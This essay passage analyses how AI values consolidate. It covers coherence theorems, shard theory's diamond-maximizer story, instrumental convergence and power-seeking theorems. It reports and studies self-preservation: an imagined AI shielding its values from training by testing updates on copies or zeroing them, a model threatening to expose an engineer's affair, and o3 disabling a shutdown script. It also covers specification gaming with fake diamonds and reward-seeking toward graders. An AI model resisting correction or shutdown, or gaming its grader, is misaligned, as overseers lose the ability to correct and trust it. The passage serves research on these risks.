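An agent may also have no rate of exchange between two things. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the standard theorem about expected utility: an agent's preferences among options, which can include gambles, fit an expected-utility maximizer if and only if they satisfy four conditions.

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
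- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to an equal chance of B when the rest of the gamble is the same.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gambles between A and C are better than B and others are worse.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that this theorem does not address waste. To show that an agent without a utility function will lose something, we need separate arguments for the theorem's conditions. In a well-known argument for transitivity, someone prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. They pay a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then accept onion in its place, and then mushroom again. They end up with the slice they started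 with and one penny less.

Completeness is harder to defend. Thornley imagines someone who can have either a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose the egg. If they still prefer neither with the dollar added, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no single scale can represent their preferences.

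They might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer even though neither swap went against their preferences. They can avoid this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Once they have given up the egg and the dollar, they refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley shows that this rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices.

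The rule makes behaviour depend on the past. Someone who has always owned the album could trade it for the egg, while someone who traded the egg and a dollar for the album could not. Both have the same preferences and the same album, and neither takes a sure loss. So an agent can treat the same offer differently in different circumstances without any of the waste in the robot example.

Wentworth reached a similar conclusion in a 2019 essay, *Why Subagents?*, which describes a committee choosing a pizza topping. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and each can veto any change. The committee keeps whichever topping it has, so it never pays for a series of trades that brings it back to where it started, but it has no utility function over toppings. Wentworth argued that committees of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, provided the preferences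 contain no cycles. This would make a mind with several values a natural alternative to a utility maximizer.

In 2023 Wentworth withdrew the argument in *Why Not Subagents?*, written with David Lorell. They imagine themselves as the committee and give the toppings these values:

| Topping | David's value | John's value |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

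John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. If the committee has mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the change. If it has anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David does. Suppose each agrees in advance to give up that veto. Changing from mushroom to anchovy leaves John worse off by 1 and David better off by 2, and changing from anchovy to pepperoni leaves David worse off by 1 and John better off by 2. If the two changes happen equally often, each member gains 1 for every pair of changes. If one change would happen more often, they can choose at random which vetoes to drop, with the odds set so that anchovy turns up as often as before. After the agreement, the committee ranks the three toppings in a single order.

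The committee with vetoes was safe from sure losses, but it missed gains that both members wanted. That point is a good reply to Wentworth's earlier essay but less effective against Thornley, because a person torn between an egg and an album may not contain two members who would each gain from a deal. Wentworth and Lorell also list unsolved problems. The members might expect different offers, and in the simplest version they look ahead when they make the agreement but not when they trade.

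Shard theory is closer to the picture of a committee, since it says that several influences compete inside one mind. But on Pope and Turner's account, most shards are no more sophisticated than a thermostat, so they can't negotiate with each other. Any agreement between them would have to come from training or deliberate planning.

### How much the waste matters

Even where inconsistency is wasteful, removing it may not be worth the trouble. Bales gives the example of a three-member company board that decides by majority vote. Two members may prefer X to Y, two Y to Z, and two Z to X, so the board as a whole has circular preferences. Companies face strong competition and still use majority votes, presumably because the losses are small or the method has other advantages.

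Consistency also takes effort that could go into something more useful, such as understanding the stock market. Most people who lose money to others do so because they know less, not because their preferences are circular. Exact consistency over a detailed description of the world would take an impossible amount of computation. Only someone who knows about an agent's inconsistency and has something suitable to trade can exploit the agent.

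Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the argument for completeness works when the aim is to predict behaviour. But Bales finds no such argument for continuity. Someone who will pay a penny to avoid any risk of a disaster, however tiny, may be strange, but they don't suffer a guaranteed loss. Bales concludes that competition and training will push AI systems toward expected-utility maximization, mostly in situations they often meet or where others could exploit them.

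How strongly training pushes the robot toward a single rate for trading items against charge depends on how often it has to clean both places on one battery. If this happens one day in 100, using two rates loses it an average of 0.01 items and 0.016 units of charge per day. A training process would have trouble detecting so small a loss among the ordinary variations in the robot's work. If it happens every day, the loss is a hundred times larger. The push toward a common currency should therefore be strongest in systems that move resources between many different tasks, which measurements on larger models can test.

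### A common currency in the brain

Animals face the same problem whenever they choose between eating, drinking and avoiding pain. Vamplew and colleagues accept that something like a common currency may exist in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that seems to produce value signals for possible rewards. But they argue that the exchange rates change with context. The region's signal for food is higher when the animal is hungry, and its signal for drink is higher when it is thirsty.

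This is weaker evidence against a single set of preferences than it appears. A person who will pay $10 for a sandwich before lunch and $2 afterwards may have one consistent utility function, because the sandwich does more for them when they are hungry. A better test would keep the outcome the same, for example by checking whether people ordering next Friday's dinner on Monday will pay more if they are hungry when they order. Monday's hunger doesn't change what Friday's dinner will do for them.

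Vamplew and colleagues also argue that pain and hunger couldn't share one reward signal, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. But a single scale can account for urgency by ranking "treat the wound now and eat later" above the reverse. Different timescales give the body good reason to have separate sensors, but they don't show that it has separate rankings.

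Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, is probably not the common currency, although unexpected rewards of many kinds trigger its release. It seems to signal the difference between the reward that arrives and the reward the animal expected. If an animal expects a meal worth 10 and gets it, the difference is zero, while an unexpected snack worth 2 gives a difference of 2. A signal that is stronger for the snack than for the meal can't be the scale on which the animal compares them.

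More recently, some critics have doubted that brains choose by comparing values, though a brain that chose some other way might still need to estimate value in order to learn. Resolving this dispute wouldn't show whether a brain trades one good for another at the same rate in every setting. It could trade food for safety at a constant rate without a value signal, just as Robert can save lives efficiently without having a price in mind. Even if there were a common signal, the brain could compute it differently at home and at work.

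## A plan to train a diamond-maximizing AI: what happens when an agent reflects on its values

People who notice that they trade safety for food at one rate at home and another at work can decide to make the rates consistent. An AI that could inspect and edit its own network might do this more thoroughly. Reflection, in which an agent examines and revises its own values, could therefore consolidate those values across contexts even if training doesn't.

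Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, imagined how this might go in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022). The title refers to an older puzzle, Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, in which the task is to write a program that would create as much diamond as physically possible if run on an impossibly large computer. Diamond suits the puzzle because physics makes it fairly clear what counts as diamond.

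Turner aims to use ordinary training methods to get an AI that makes a great many diamonds, even if it cares about other things too. Turner thinks a pure diamond maximizer, a more ambitious goal, would be extremely hard to train. Human safety isn't part of the exercise. In the story the AI kills everyone, and Turner still counts the outcome as a success because the AI goes on to make diamonds. Turner invented the details to make the idea concrete, not as a forecast.

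### From approaching diamonds to planning for them

The AI is a network pretrained on a large body of data. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk toward diamonds because they want them, and it therefore has a concept of diamond before reinforcement begins. Trainers then reward it for approaching a diamond and penalize it for approaching a sapphire, some chairs or a shiny white object. Few of the network's other concepts separate the rewarded approaches from the penalized ones as well as its diamond concept does, so Turner expects the updates to build a simple rule that makes the AI approach a diamond when one is nearby.

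At this point the network can't plan far ahead and doesn't know that anyone is training it, so it can't yet approach diamonds just to satisfy its trainers while caring about something else.

The trainers then set harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, always with a diamond and a reward at the end. Success at each task strengthens the skills used in it, but success at any of them also strengthens the diamond value, which becomes active in more and more situations. The trainers also offer gambles, penalizing the AI for taking two diamonds for certain and rewarding it for taking a 50% chance of five. The gamble is worth 2.5 diamonds on average, so this pushes the AI toward maximizing the average number of diamonds, at least in similar choices.

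Turner imagines that the AI ends up with these values:

| Value | When it is active |
|---|---|
| Acquiring diamonds | In most situations |
| Being near diamonds | When the AI can easily bring them close |
| Seeing diamonds | When they are nearby |
| Producing diamonds | When materials and technology are nearby |
| Gaining power | In most situations, especially when the AI could gain options or improve its chance of survival |
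| Reward | Where reward used to be easy to get |
| Playing games | When a video game is nearby |
| Winning games | During a game |
| Human approval (weak) | Near people, in settings like those of early training |

### How the AI begins to guard its values

Throughout this training, the AI keeps learning to predict what it will observe, which depends partly on what it does. Turner compares the AI to a person who wants pretzels only when there is a bag of them nearby. A person who doesn't know this about themselves will wrongly predict that they can walk past the bag and leave the house without eating any. An AI that learns from such errors should come to know which situations activate which of its values. It should also learn to predict how further training would change those values.

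The diamond value then counts against any plan that would weaken it, for the same reason Gandhi refuses the pill. Turner suggests that the AI could try out each update on a copy of itself, restore an earlier version if its values have shifted, or set the size of the updates to zero.

With several values, the AI has more to guard against than an agent with a single goal. Seeking power is useful in many tasks, so training may keep strengthening the AI's power-seeking value relative to its others. A new setting might activate that value more strongly than the training settings did. The AI might also rewrite itself hastily while one value is unusually active.

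Finally, the AI removes its own inconsistencies. Suppose it values both looking at diamonds and acquiring them. It sees some nearby, goes to look at them, and misses a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. It would have done better by both values if it had acquired the distant diamonds first and looked at the nearby ones afterwards. Turner expects the AI to rewrite itself to capture all such gains, and to end up with one utility function that is active in every situation. Turner calls this a values handshake.

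The example is a good reason for the AI to change the order of two actions, but it doesn't determine what the AI should do when it can't satisfy both values.

### Nate Soares on how reflection resolves conflicts

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares replied in October 2022 with *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. He expected that tasks hard enough to teach the AI to think would also reward other internal goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Even its diamond-related values might be about glittering things or stones cut in a certain style. He also thought that which values survive reflection depends heavily on how the agent resolves conflicts between them.

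We can't tell from a value's strength in everyday life whether it will survive reflection. For example, most people couldn't bring themselves to kill 100,000 people one by one, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant victims, or less about those in front of them. Or a person might greatly enjoy mocking their opponents and feel only slightly uneasy about it, but stop after thinking it over.

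Turner replied that the AI would judge any proposed utility function by its present values, so a diamond-loving AI would reject one that led to no diamonds. He agreed that a value's strength in everyday decisions isn't enough for it to survive reflection. The value also has to be active during reflection, and it may not survive if it directly opposes other powerful values, as mockery opposes kindness. Turner had never claimed that diamonds would be the only thing the AI cared about.

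This reply works if the diamond value has the most influence while the AI is choosing among proposals, which Soares doubted. One reader suggested treating reflection as a context like any other. We can then ask how much of a value formed in mazes and chess games carries over when the AI thinks about itself. Another reader expected the values most closely tied to planning, such as curiosity or seeking power, to dominate. On this view, the AI would plan around its other values, as a person plans around a craving for ice cream.

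Trainers could reward the AI whenever it reflects and reports that it wants more diamonds, but that may not be the conclusion it acts on.

One commenter also pointed to humans, who have many interests that compete with having children yet still have them as they become more capable. Another answered that educated and wealthy people tend to have fewer children, and that contraception, pets and consumer spending serve other values at the expense of having children. The first replied that some people want large families even where contraception and education are easy to get. The example suggests that new options can greatly reduce a value's effect on behaviour without eliminating it. But it is weak evidence about reflection, because people with more options may choose differently without having revised their values.

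### John Wentworth on convincing fakes

Wentworth thought most of the story's steps were right but saw a fatal flaw in the rewards. Trainers make mistakes, and the dangerous kind is rewarding the AI for approaching a convincing fake diamond. A value for whatever people take to be a diamond fits every reward, but a value for real diamonds doesn't fit the rewards for fakes. Penalizing the fakes that trainers recognize doesn't solve the problem, because people don't take those to be diamonds. Wentworth mentioned a well-known experiment in which an AI learned to hold a gripper in front of a ball so that it appeared to be grabbing the ball.

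Turner answered that the AI already has a concept of diamond when reinforcement begins, but knows nothing about how its trainers hand out rewards. Wentworth replied that the AI only needs to learn a simple pattern in the trainers' mistakes, and that "diamond, or a fake good enough to fool most people" is a natural category, since jewellers use both in similar ways. Turner then agreed that the AI might come to value both diamonds and the appearance of diamonds, but expected the second value to stay weaker because, for instance, a text game about collecting diamonds gives the AI nothing to look at.

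How much the fakes matter depends on how rewards accumulate. Suppose the AI receives 1,000 rewards, 100 of them for fakes. If each reward adds one unit to every value that fits it, the diamond value ends up at 900 and the appearance value at 1,000. If each reward instead multiplies those values by 1.05, the appearance value ends up about 130 times (1.05<sup>100</sup>) as strong as the diamond value. Wentworth expected something like multiplication, and Turner expected something closer to addition. Neither had measurements, and Wentworth later said the objection didn't depend on exponential growth.

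In a later TurnTrout essay, Turner said the objection was about specification gaming, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. An AI that collects fake diamonds wants the fakes rather than reward, so Wentworth could be right even if reward never becomes the goal. Turner's correction about pretraining also weakens the original reply, since a language model has already read about graders and how people fool them.

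Turner also argued that a value doesn't have to be flawless. In another essay, Turner says values direct the search for plans rather than being its target. Suppose the AI's diamond detector also responds strongly to certain diamond-shaped formations of bacteria on the third Tuesday of the year. Turner thinks a reflective AI wouldn't grow the bacteria, because it could predict that this would produce no diamonds. This is plausible if the AI has some other way to recognize diamonds. The argument doesn't apply to an AI that values whatever looks like a diamond, because that AI would have no reason to avoid convincing fakes.

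The outcome may depend on what the AI learns first. If it notices that fakes earn rewards before it has begun to guard its interest in diamonds, it may collect them, and each reward will strengthen the appearance value. If it already guards that interest, it can avoid the fakes and so never be rewarded for them. To do this, the AI may need only to keep pursuing real diamonds, as it was already doing, whereas Wentworth thought that controlling one's own training in this way was an advanced ability that would develop too late.

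A commenter on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* doubted that early learning would have such lasting effects in very large networks, because each update changes them so little. The commenter was very unsure, and developers also train large networks on more data, which might restore the effect. The order of training explained only a small part of the differences among the small maze agents that Brown and Young trained, which gives the doubt some support.

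### Sharing, merging and removal

Suppose the AI values both diamonds and games when it begins to reflect, and has 100 units of resources. It could spend 70 on diamonds and 30 on games. This split is likely if each value is strong enough to block a rewrite that ignores it, and if something will hold the AI to the split later. Turner expects most values above some minimum strength to get a share roughly in proportion to that strength, and to gain from specialization. For example, if one kind of comet is better for making diamonds and another for making staples, an AI that values both can use each kind for the product it suits.

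The AI could also merge its values into a weighted sum, which may lead to a very different split from the bargain. Suppose the weights are 0.7 for diamonds and 0.3 for games, and each unit of resources satisfies either value by the same amount, however many units the AI has already spent. A unit then adds 0.7 to the sum if spent on diamonds and 0.3 if spent on games, so the AI spends all 100 units on diamonds. With diminishing returns, it spends something on both. If satisfaction grows with the square root of the resources, the split is about 84 to 16. If it grows with the logarithm, the split is 70 to 30, the same as in the bargain.

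*Why Not Subagents?* lists self-modification among the ways to make an agreement of this kind binding. It argues that some agreement would be an improvement, but doesn't show which one the AI will reach. Bargaining between people often fails because each side hides what it would accept. An AI that can read its own network might avoid this problem, if it can tell what its values are.

The strongest value could instead remove the rest, but only if it controls the rewriting and nothing can block it. Turner expects removal mainly where values are directly opposed, and a deal where they merely compete for resources. But in this example the diamond value still loses 30 units in a deal. If that value alone determines what the AI rewrites, the loss is a reason to delete the interest in games, even though games and diamonds aren't opposed.

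All of this assumes that the agent's values can evaluate a rewrite. One reader complained that shard theory doesn't explain how reflexes, such as moving toward a visible diamond, become something like rational agents that negotiate. Turner agreed that this was a substantial gap. In the reply to Soares, Turner also agreed that reflection needed much more serious thought, and gave a mathematical theory of coalitions among values as an example.

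### Values that are inactive during reflection

Turner's handshake includes only the values that are active at the time. The AI's interest in playing games is active when a video game is nearby, so if the AI rewrites itself when there are no games around, that interest may have no influence on the result.

The value might become active anyway, because thinking about something can activate a value, as when the child lying in the dark thinks about breakfast and wants juice. The AI would probably think of games when considering a proposal to stop caring about them, but it might not if the proposal were to delete some little-used weights and it hadn't worked out what they do.

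While playing a game, the AI could also make a rule against later removing its interest in games, much as someone who expects to drink at a party can give a friend their car keys beforehand. This works only if the interest already influences long-term planning, so it wouldn't protect a simple reflex. Without such a rule, the interest's survival depends on which values are active when the AI considers removing it. Based on those values, the AI might still keep it because games are good practice, or because deletion is hard to undo.

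Without such protection, a narrow value is unlikely to last. In the worst case, each revision deletes every value that is inactive at the time. If the AI revises itself at ten unrelated moments, a value that is active in 99% of situations has a 90% chance of surviving them all. The chance falls to 35% for a value active in 90% of situations, and to about one in a thousand for a value active in half of them. Values that are active almost everywhere would therefore be more likely to survive than the others, however strong the others are in their own settings.

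Philosophers face a similar question about which judgments should count. In the method of reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts their general principles and judgments about particular cases until the two agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the mainstream view is that only considered judgments count, meaning those people make in conditions unlikely to distort them. David Lewis instead held that there is no real equilibrium if our theories conflict with "what we cannot help thinking outside the philosophy room".

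People often fail Lewis's test. Turner describes deciding not to open a web page because doing so would reinforce an unwanted habit, and sometimes opening it anyway. An AI that can edit its own weights might make such decisions last, but only if it finds all the weights involved.

Reflection could also deactivate a value unintentionally. In one of Turner's examples, an AI believes it is a robot and then discovers it is running on many computers in a server farm. If it no longer thinks of itself as having a location, its interest in being near diamonds might never activate again.

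## Resources, information and staying in operation: subgoals that many values share

In most situations, Turner's imagined diamond AI valued gaining power, because power helped it in mazes, in chess and in the search for diamonds. Context-bound values might therefore produce similar behaviour everywhere without merging, since some means, such as energy, information and staying switched on, could serve different ends. A means that serves many different ends is called a convergent instrumental subgoal.

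### The same means for many ends

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone counteracts them. They include self-improvement, self-protection and acquiring resources. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a published talk on the paper, gives the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. It can't play if someone turns it off, so it tries to prevent that. It could play more with more time, energy and matter, so it tries to get those too, and nothing in its goal makes it care whom it hurts.

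Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same subgoals, because these would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal for a wide range of goals and situations. An agent could try to stay in operation and gain resources without fearing death or enjoying being rich.

Bostrom adds several conditions. An agent has this reason to survive only if its goal extends into the future, and software that can copy itself may have no reason to preserve any particular copy. Rivals can make resources too difficult to acquire. Intelligence also has drawbacks, and some animals give it up. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

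### What the theorems prove

Before working on shard theory, Turner expressed a version of the thesis mathematically. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) considers an agent in a world with a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent follows an optimal policy, one that earns as much reward as possible. The paper studies which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

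Suppose a robot is at a fork. Going left leads to permanent shutdown. Going right leads through a hall to three rooms, and the robot can stay in any of them. It maximizes its average reward over unlimited time, so only the place where it ends up matters. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to shutdown and the three rooms. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of them, so going left is optimal in those six and going right is optimal in the other 18.

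The general proof works by swapping rewards. If shutdown has the highest reward, swapping its reward with a room's makes going right optimal. The assignments that favour shutdown therefore can't outnumber those that favour the rooms. This holds whatever the four numbers are, and "most" in the theorems refers to this count of reassignments.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. If the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can't leave has a power of 1/2. A state where it can choose between two permanent outcomes has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two such numbers is 2/3 on average.

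The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man if we keep the rules but replace the score with arbitrary rewards. For most such rewards, an optimal player avoids dying immediately, because staying alive lets it reach many other outcomes, and at least one of them is usually better.

These results assume that the agent is optimal and can see the whole state of its world. The shutdown result also requires the agent to give enough weight to later rewards. In the paper's main example, an agent that cares only about the next step is equally likely to prefer left or right if all states have rewards drawn from the same distribution. The theorems also count every reassignment of rewards to states equally, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't choose rewards at random.

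### Turner's later warnings

The theorems assume an agent that does whatever earns the most reward. Turner later argued that training with a reward needn't produce such an agent, and criticized the 2019 paper for assuming it would. Turner added disclaimers to the paper and regretted spending thousands of hours on such theorems.

Turner also came to agree with a critic who had called it misguided to think about optimal policies at all. The critic pointed out that the best arrangement of human neurons for reproduction would probably have us born with vast amounts of knowledge, but that this doesn't help us predict what people do. Similarly, it may be optimal for a cleaning robot to stop its trainer from switching it off at night, but a robot that has never learned anything about its switch won't try.

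A sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the assumption of optimality. It requires only that a decision procedure be retargetable, which roughly means that changing some setting, such as the goal, can redirect it from one outcome to any of several others. For example, a procedure might have a setting numbered from 1 to 6 and choose A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. The procedure needs no intelligence, but five of its six settings lead to B. A procedure that always chooses A isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

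Turner thinks the sequel has a better chance of applying to real training, and he still considers the theorems informative about agents that choose actions for their consequences. But training isn't always retargetable. The smaller model that Clay and colleagues trained never learned to produce the film quotation, even though the reward favoured it. The theorem also counts possible settings, which doesn't show what a network learns from the rewards it receives.

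### How a shared means could become the most general value

Credit assignment is another way shared subgoals can arise. Suppose a robot trains in ten contexts, such as washing floors, delivering parcels and watering plants. Each context has its own goal, but the robot needs a charged battery in all of them. It receives 100 rewards in each context, and each reward adds one unit to the robot's value for that context's goal and one to its value for charge. After training, the robot's value for each goal has a strength of 100, and its value for charge has a strength of 1,000.

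In an eleventh context that involves none of the ten ends, the robot's values for those ends are inactive, but its value for charge is as strong as before. Charge has become its most general value, although the designers never wanted charge for its own sake.

At first the robot may charge itself only because it wants to wash floors. But if the rewards also strengthen charging directly, the robot may eventually charge itself when no other value is active, which would mean it wants charge for its own sake. To check, we could let it learn that the building will close tonight and that no work is left. If it wants charge only as a means, it will have no reason to plug itself in.

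The same argument applies to anything that helps in every context, including working out what the grader will reward. More varied training would favour whatever the added contexts have in common.

Values that share a subgoal are partly consolidated. We could predict that the robot will look for a charger in an unfamiliar building without knowing what it will do afterwards. But it might give up ten minutes of floor-washing for a unit of charge and only two minutes of parcel delivery for the same amount, in which case it still has no common scale for comparing its values.

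The count of 1,000 probably exaggerates the effect. In Williams's smallest case, with a step size of 0.1, a reward raises an action's probability by 0.08 if that probability starts at 0.2, but by only 0.001 if it starts at 0.99. Once the robot charges itself reliably, further rewards have little effect. Charging also brings no reward by itself, so a robot that stays on its charger all day does badly in all ten contexts. Training should therefore teach the robot to charge when its battery is low, and that habit would be harmless in an eleventh context.

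### When a means counts as an end

If a means did become an end, even a small mistake could do a lot of damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows this for reward functions, as opposed to values inside a network. In its opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes the taste, but look for healthier ice cream if she chose the vegetables for her health.

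Their formal example has three states:

| State | True reward per step | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Stay, or try to move on, which works with a small probability ε |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Stay, or move on to the terminal goal |
| Terminal goal | M, a large number | Return to the common state |

The best policy always tries to move on. If M is 100 and ε is 0.01, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state. The cycle earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 per step.

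Now suppose the designers use a slightly wrong reward function:

r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V

- r is the true reward of a state.
- V is the value of the state, which measures how much reward the agent can expect from there on if it follows the best policy, compared with the long-run average.
- β is the degree to which the designers have confused the two.
- r̂ is the resulting reward. Rescaling it or adding a constant makes no difference.

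The instrumental goal has a high value because the reward of 100 is one step away. If we set V to zero in the common state, V is about 97 at the instrumental goal and 99 at the terminal goal. With β at 5%, the wrong rewards for the three states are 0, about 3.9 and about 100. Staying at the instrumental goal earns 3.9 per step, while the full cycle averages about 103.9/102, or 1.02. An agent that maximizes the wrong reward therefore follows the worst policy. With these numbers, any β above roughly 2% leads to this result.

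Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens however small β is, if M is large enough and ε small enough. They also show how a large β could arise. People often prefer an action because of where it leads, but a common method of learning rewards from their choices assumes they care only about the rewards in the part they are shown. Given unlimited comparisons of single steps, the method learns V instead of r.

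Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must use a ladder to reach a key. A 2018 experiment trained an agent with a reward function learned from people, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The game meets the two conditions that Marklund and colleagues consider dangerous. The agent can't keep returning to the state people want, but it can stay indefinitely in a promising state that achieves little. A battery charger could be such a place for the cleaning robot.

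This doesn't show that credit assignment turns means into ends, because many algorithms reinforce an action according to how much it raises the expected reward. In the three-state example, arriving at the instrumental goal raises V by about 97, whereas staying there incurs a penalty of 1 and doesn't raise V. An algorithm with accurate estimates would reinforce getting there and discourage staying.

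Evolution is better evidence that means can become ends. Marklund and colleagues mention the common explanation that people want food and play for their own sake because these desires helped our ancestors pass on their genes. But evolution did this by building our inborn rewards, which differs from a network turning means into ends under a reward that someone else has fixed.

### Means that help in only some contexts

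The ten-context argument also assumes that the same means helps everywhere. Suppose that each context again involves 100 updates, and that each update adds one unit to a subgoal that helps there and subtracts one from a subgoal that gets in the way:

| Subgoal | Contexts where it helps | Contexts where it gets in the way | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the battery charged | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |
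| Exploring the building first | 6 | 0 | 600 |
| Collecting spare tools | 3 | 7 | −400 |

The robot could still learn to collect tools in the three contexts where they help. That would be an ordinary context-bound value, like the one the child learned by reaching for juice in the kitchen but not in the garden.

Updates that reinforce acquiring tools, charge and money add up to a general subgoal of acquiring resources only to the extent that the network represents these things as similar. A language model may well have a general concept of resources from pretraining, but a small maze-solving network probably has nothing like it.

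Gathering information is a good candidate for a shared subgoal, since it helps with most tasks. Staying in operation is a better candidate for game-playing agents than for chatbots. An agent that dies early in Pac-Man misses the reward it could have earned later, so training reinforces avoiding ghosts. If nothing a chatbot writes affects when its training attempts end, reward can't directly reinforce avoiding shutdown. The chatbot might still resist shutdown because its training text describes AI systems that do, or because it infers that it can't finish a task after being shut down.

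### Narrow and short-term aims

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Improving its own mind or hoarding resources would delay the milk. Bostrom points out that even a goal as limited as making 32 paperclips could lead to endless resource acquisition, because the agent could keep checking that it had really made 32. But this requires that the agent have nothing it would rather do and that it can keep checking without giving up anything it cares about. A context-bound value for making paperclips might become inactive when the agent leaves the workshop.

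Short jobs also make large investments less worthwhile. Suppose the robot picks up 10 items an hour, and an upgrade would take five hours and double its speed. In an eight-hour job, it would pick up 60 items with the upgrade and 80 without. Over ten such jobs, it would pick up 1,500 items with the upgrade and 800 without.

If a separate value controls each job and covers only outcomes within that job, none of these values gives the robot a reason to choose the upgrade. That would take something that adds up the benefits across jobs. Large-scale resource-seeking may therefore require some consolidation first. Training could also produce resource-seeking directly, but only if upgrades last from one job to the next and the training updates account for rewards from later jobs.

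### Gallow on randomly chosen desires

Gallow also objects that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Gallow tests Bostrom's thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are random, and calculating which choices she is likely to make.

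For any two options in a one-off choice, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. If she wants to calculate digits of pi, for instance, she may not want to interrupt the calculation to gather resources. Turner's robot at the fork is different because going right gives it a further choice, so it can pick the best of three rooms.

Gallow does find three biases. One is toward options that leave less to chance, assuming that Sia's desires follow a normal distribution. Another is toward options that give her more choices later. For example, if she can take today's prize or wait and choose from four others, and all five are equally likely to be her favourite, she has an 80% chance of waiting.

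Sia's third bias is toward keeping her desires. Suppose she can keep them and then choose between two outcomes, or change them and end up with a third. If her present desires are equally likely to rank any of the three highest, she has a two-thirds chance of keeping them. This assumes that she judges the future by her present desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent that let its goals change would not necessarily be irrational in its choice of means.

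A preference for more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. If Sia picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, then other things being equal, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because most of the available plans begin with playing.

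Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe. The result is less relevant to trained systems, because their desires aren't random and Gallow sets aside the possibility that training makes some desires more likely than others. In the robot's ten contexts, charging was worth what the robot gave up to do it, which is why the rewards strengthened it. Charging can be useful without being worth pursuing, and this difference becomes important in a new context, where the robot may keep charging even though what it gives up has changed.

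### Language models that resist shutdown

Marklund and colleagues cite two 2025 press reports on fears that AI systems may resist shutdown. *Fortune* reported that a new Anthropic model had threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. This happened in a fictional test scenario. *The Wall Street Journal* described an experiment by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Palisade gave OpenAI's o3 a script that would switch the model off while it was working on a series of maths problems. The model disabled the script in 79 of 100 trials, and in 7 of 100 when it was instructed to allow the shutdown.

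Both results fit a learned subgoal of staying in operation, but they have other possible explanations. The maths problems were unfinished, so o3 may have treated the script as an obstacle to completing them. The drop from 79 to 7 suggests that much of the resistance came from how o3 interpreted its instructions, since a model with a strong goal of staying in operation for its own sake would have had the same reason to resist in both versions. Models are also trained on many stories about computers that refuse to be switched off, such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and a test that gives a model both a threat to its existence and a damaging secret resembles such a story.

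In a more informative test, researchers would schedule the shutdown for after the last problem, or tell the model that another copy will finish the work. If the model still resisted, finishing the task couldn't be the reason. Researchers could then run the test on versions of the model from before, during and after reinforcement learning. If credit assignment produced the subgoal, resistance should grow during training, and grow most in models whose training tasks rewarded them for staying in operation.

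## OpenAI's o3 and its grader: a test of whether reward becomes the goal

During reinforcement learning, an automated process called a grader scores o3's outputs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked how far o3's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They call this dependence reward-seeking. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, compared versions of o3 from different stages of training and found that reward-seeking grew as training progressed.

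The versions came from a training run aimed at capabilities, and none had been through safety training. The results therefore describe what reinforcement learning on tasks did to o3, not the model that OpenAI released.

### Why ordinary behaviour isn't enough

If the grader rewards exactly what users want, a model whose goal is to help users writes the same programs as a model whose goal is to pass the grader's tests. As with the self-driving car, we then can't tell which goal a model has by watching it work.

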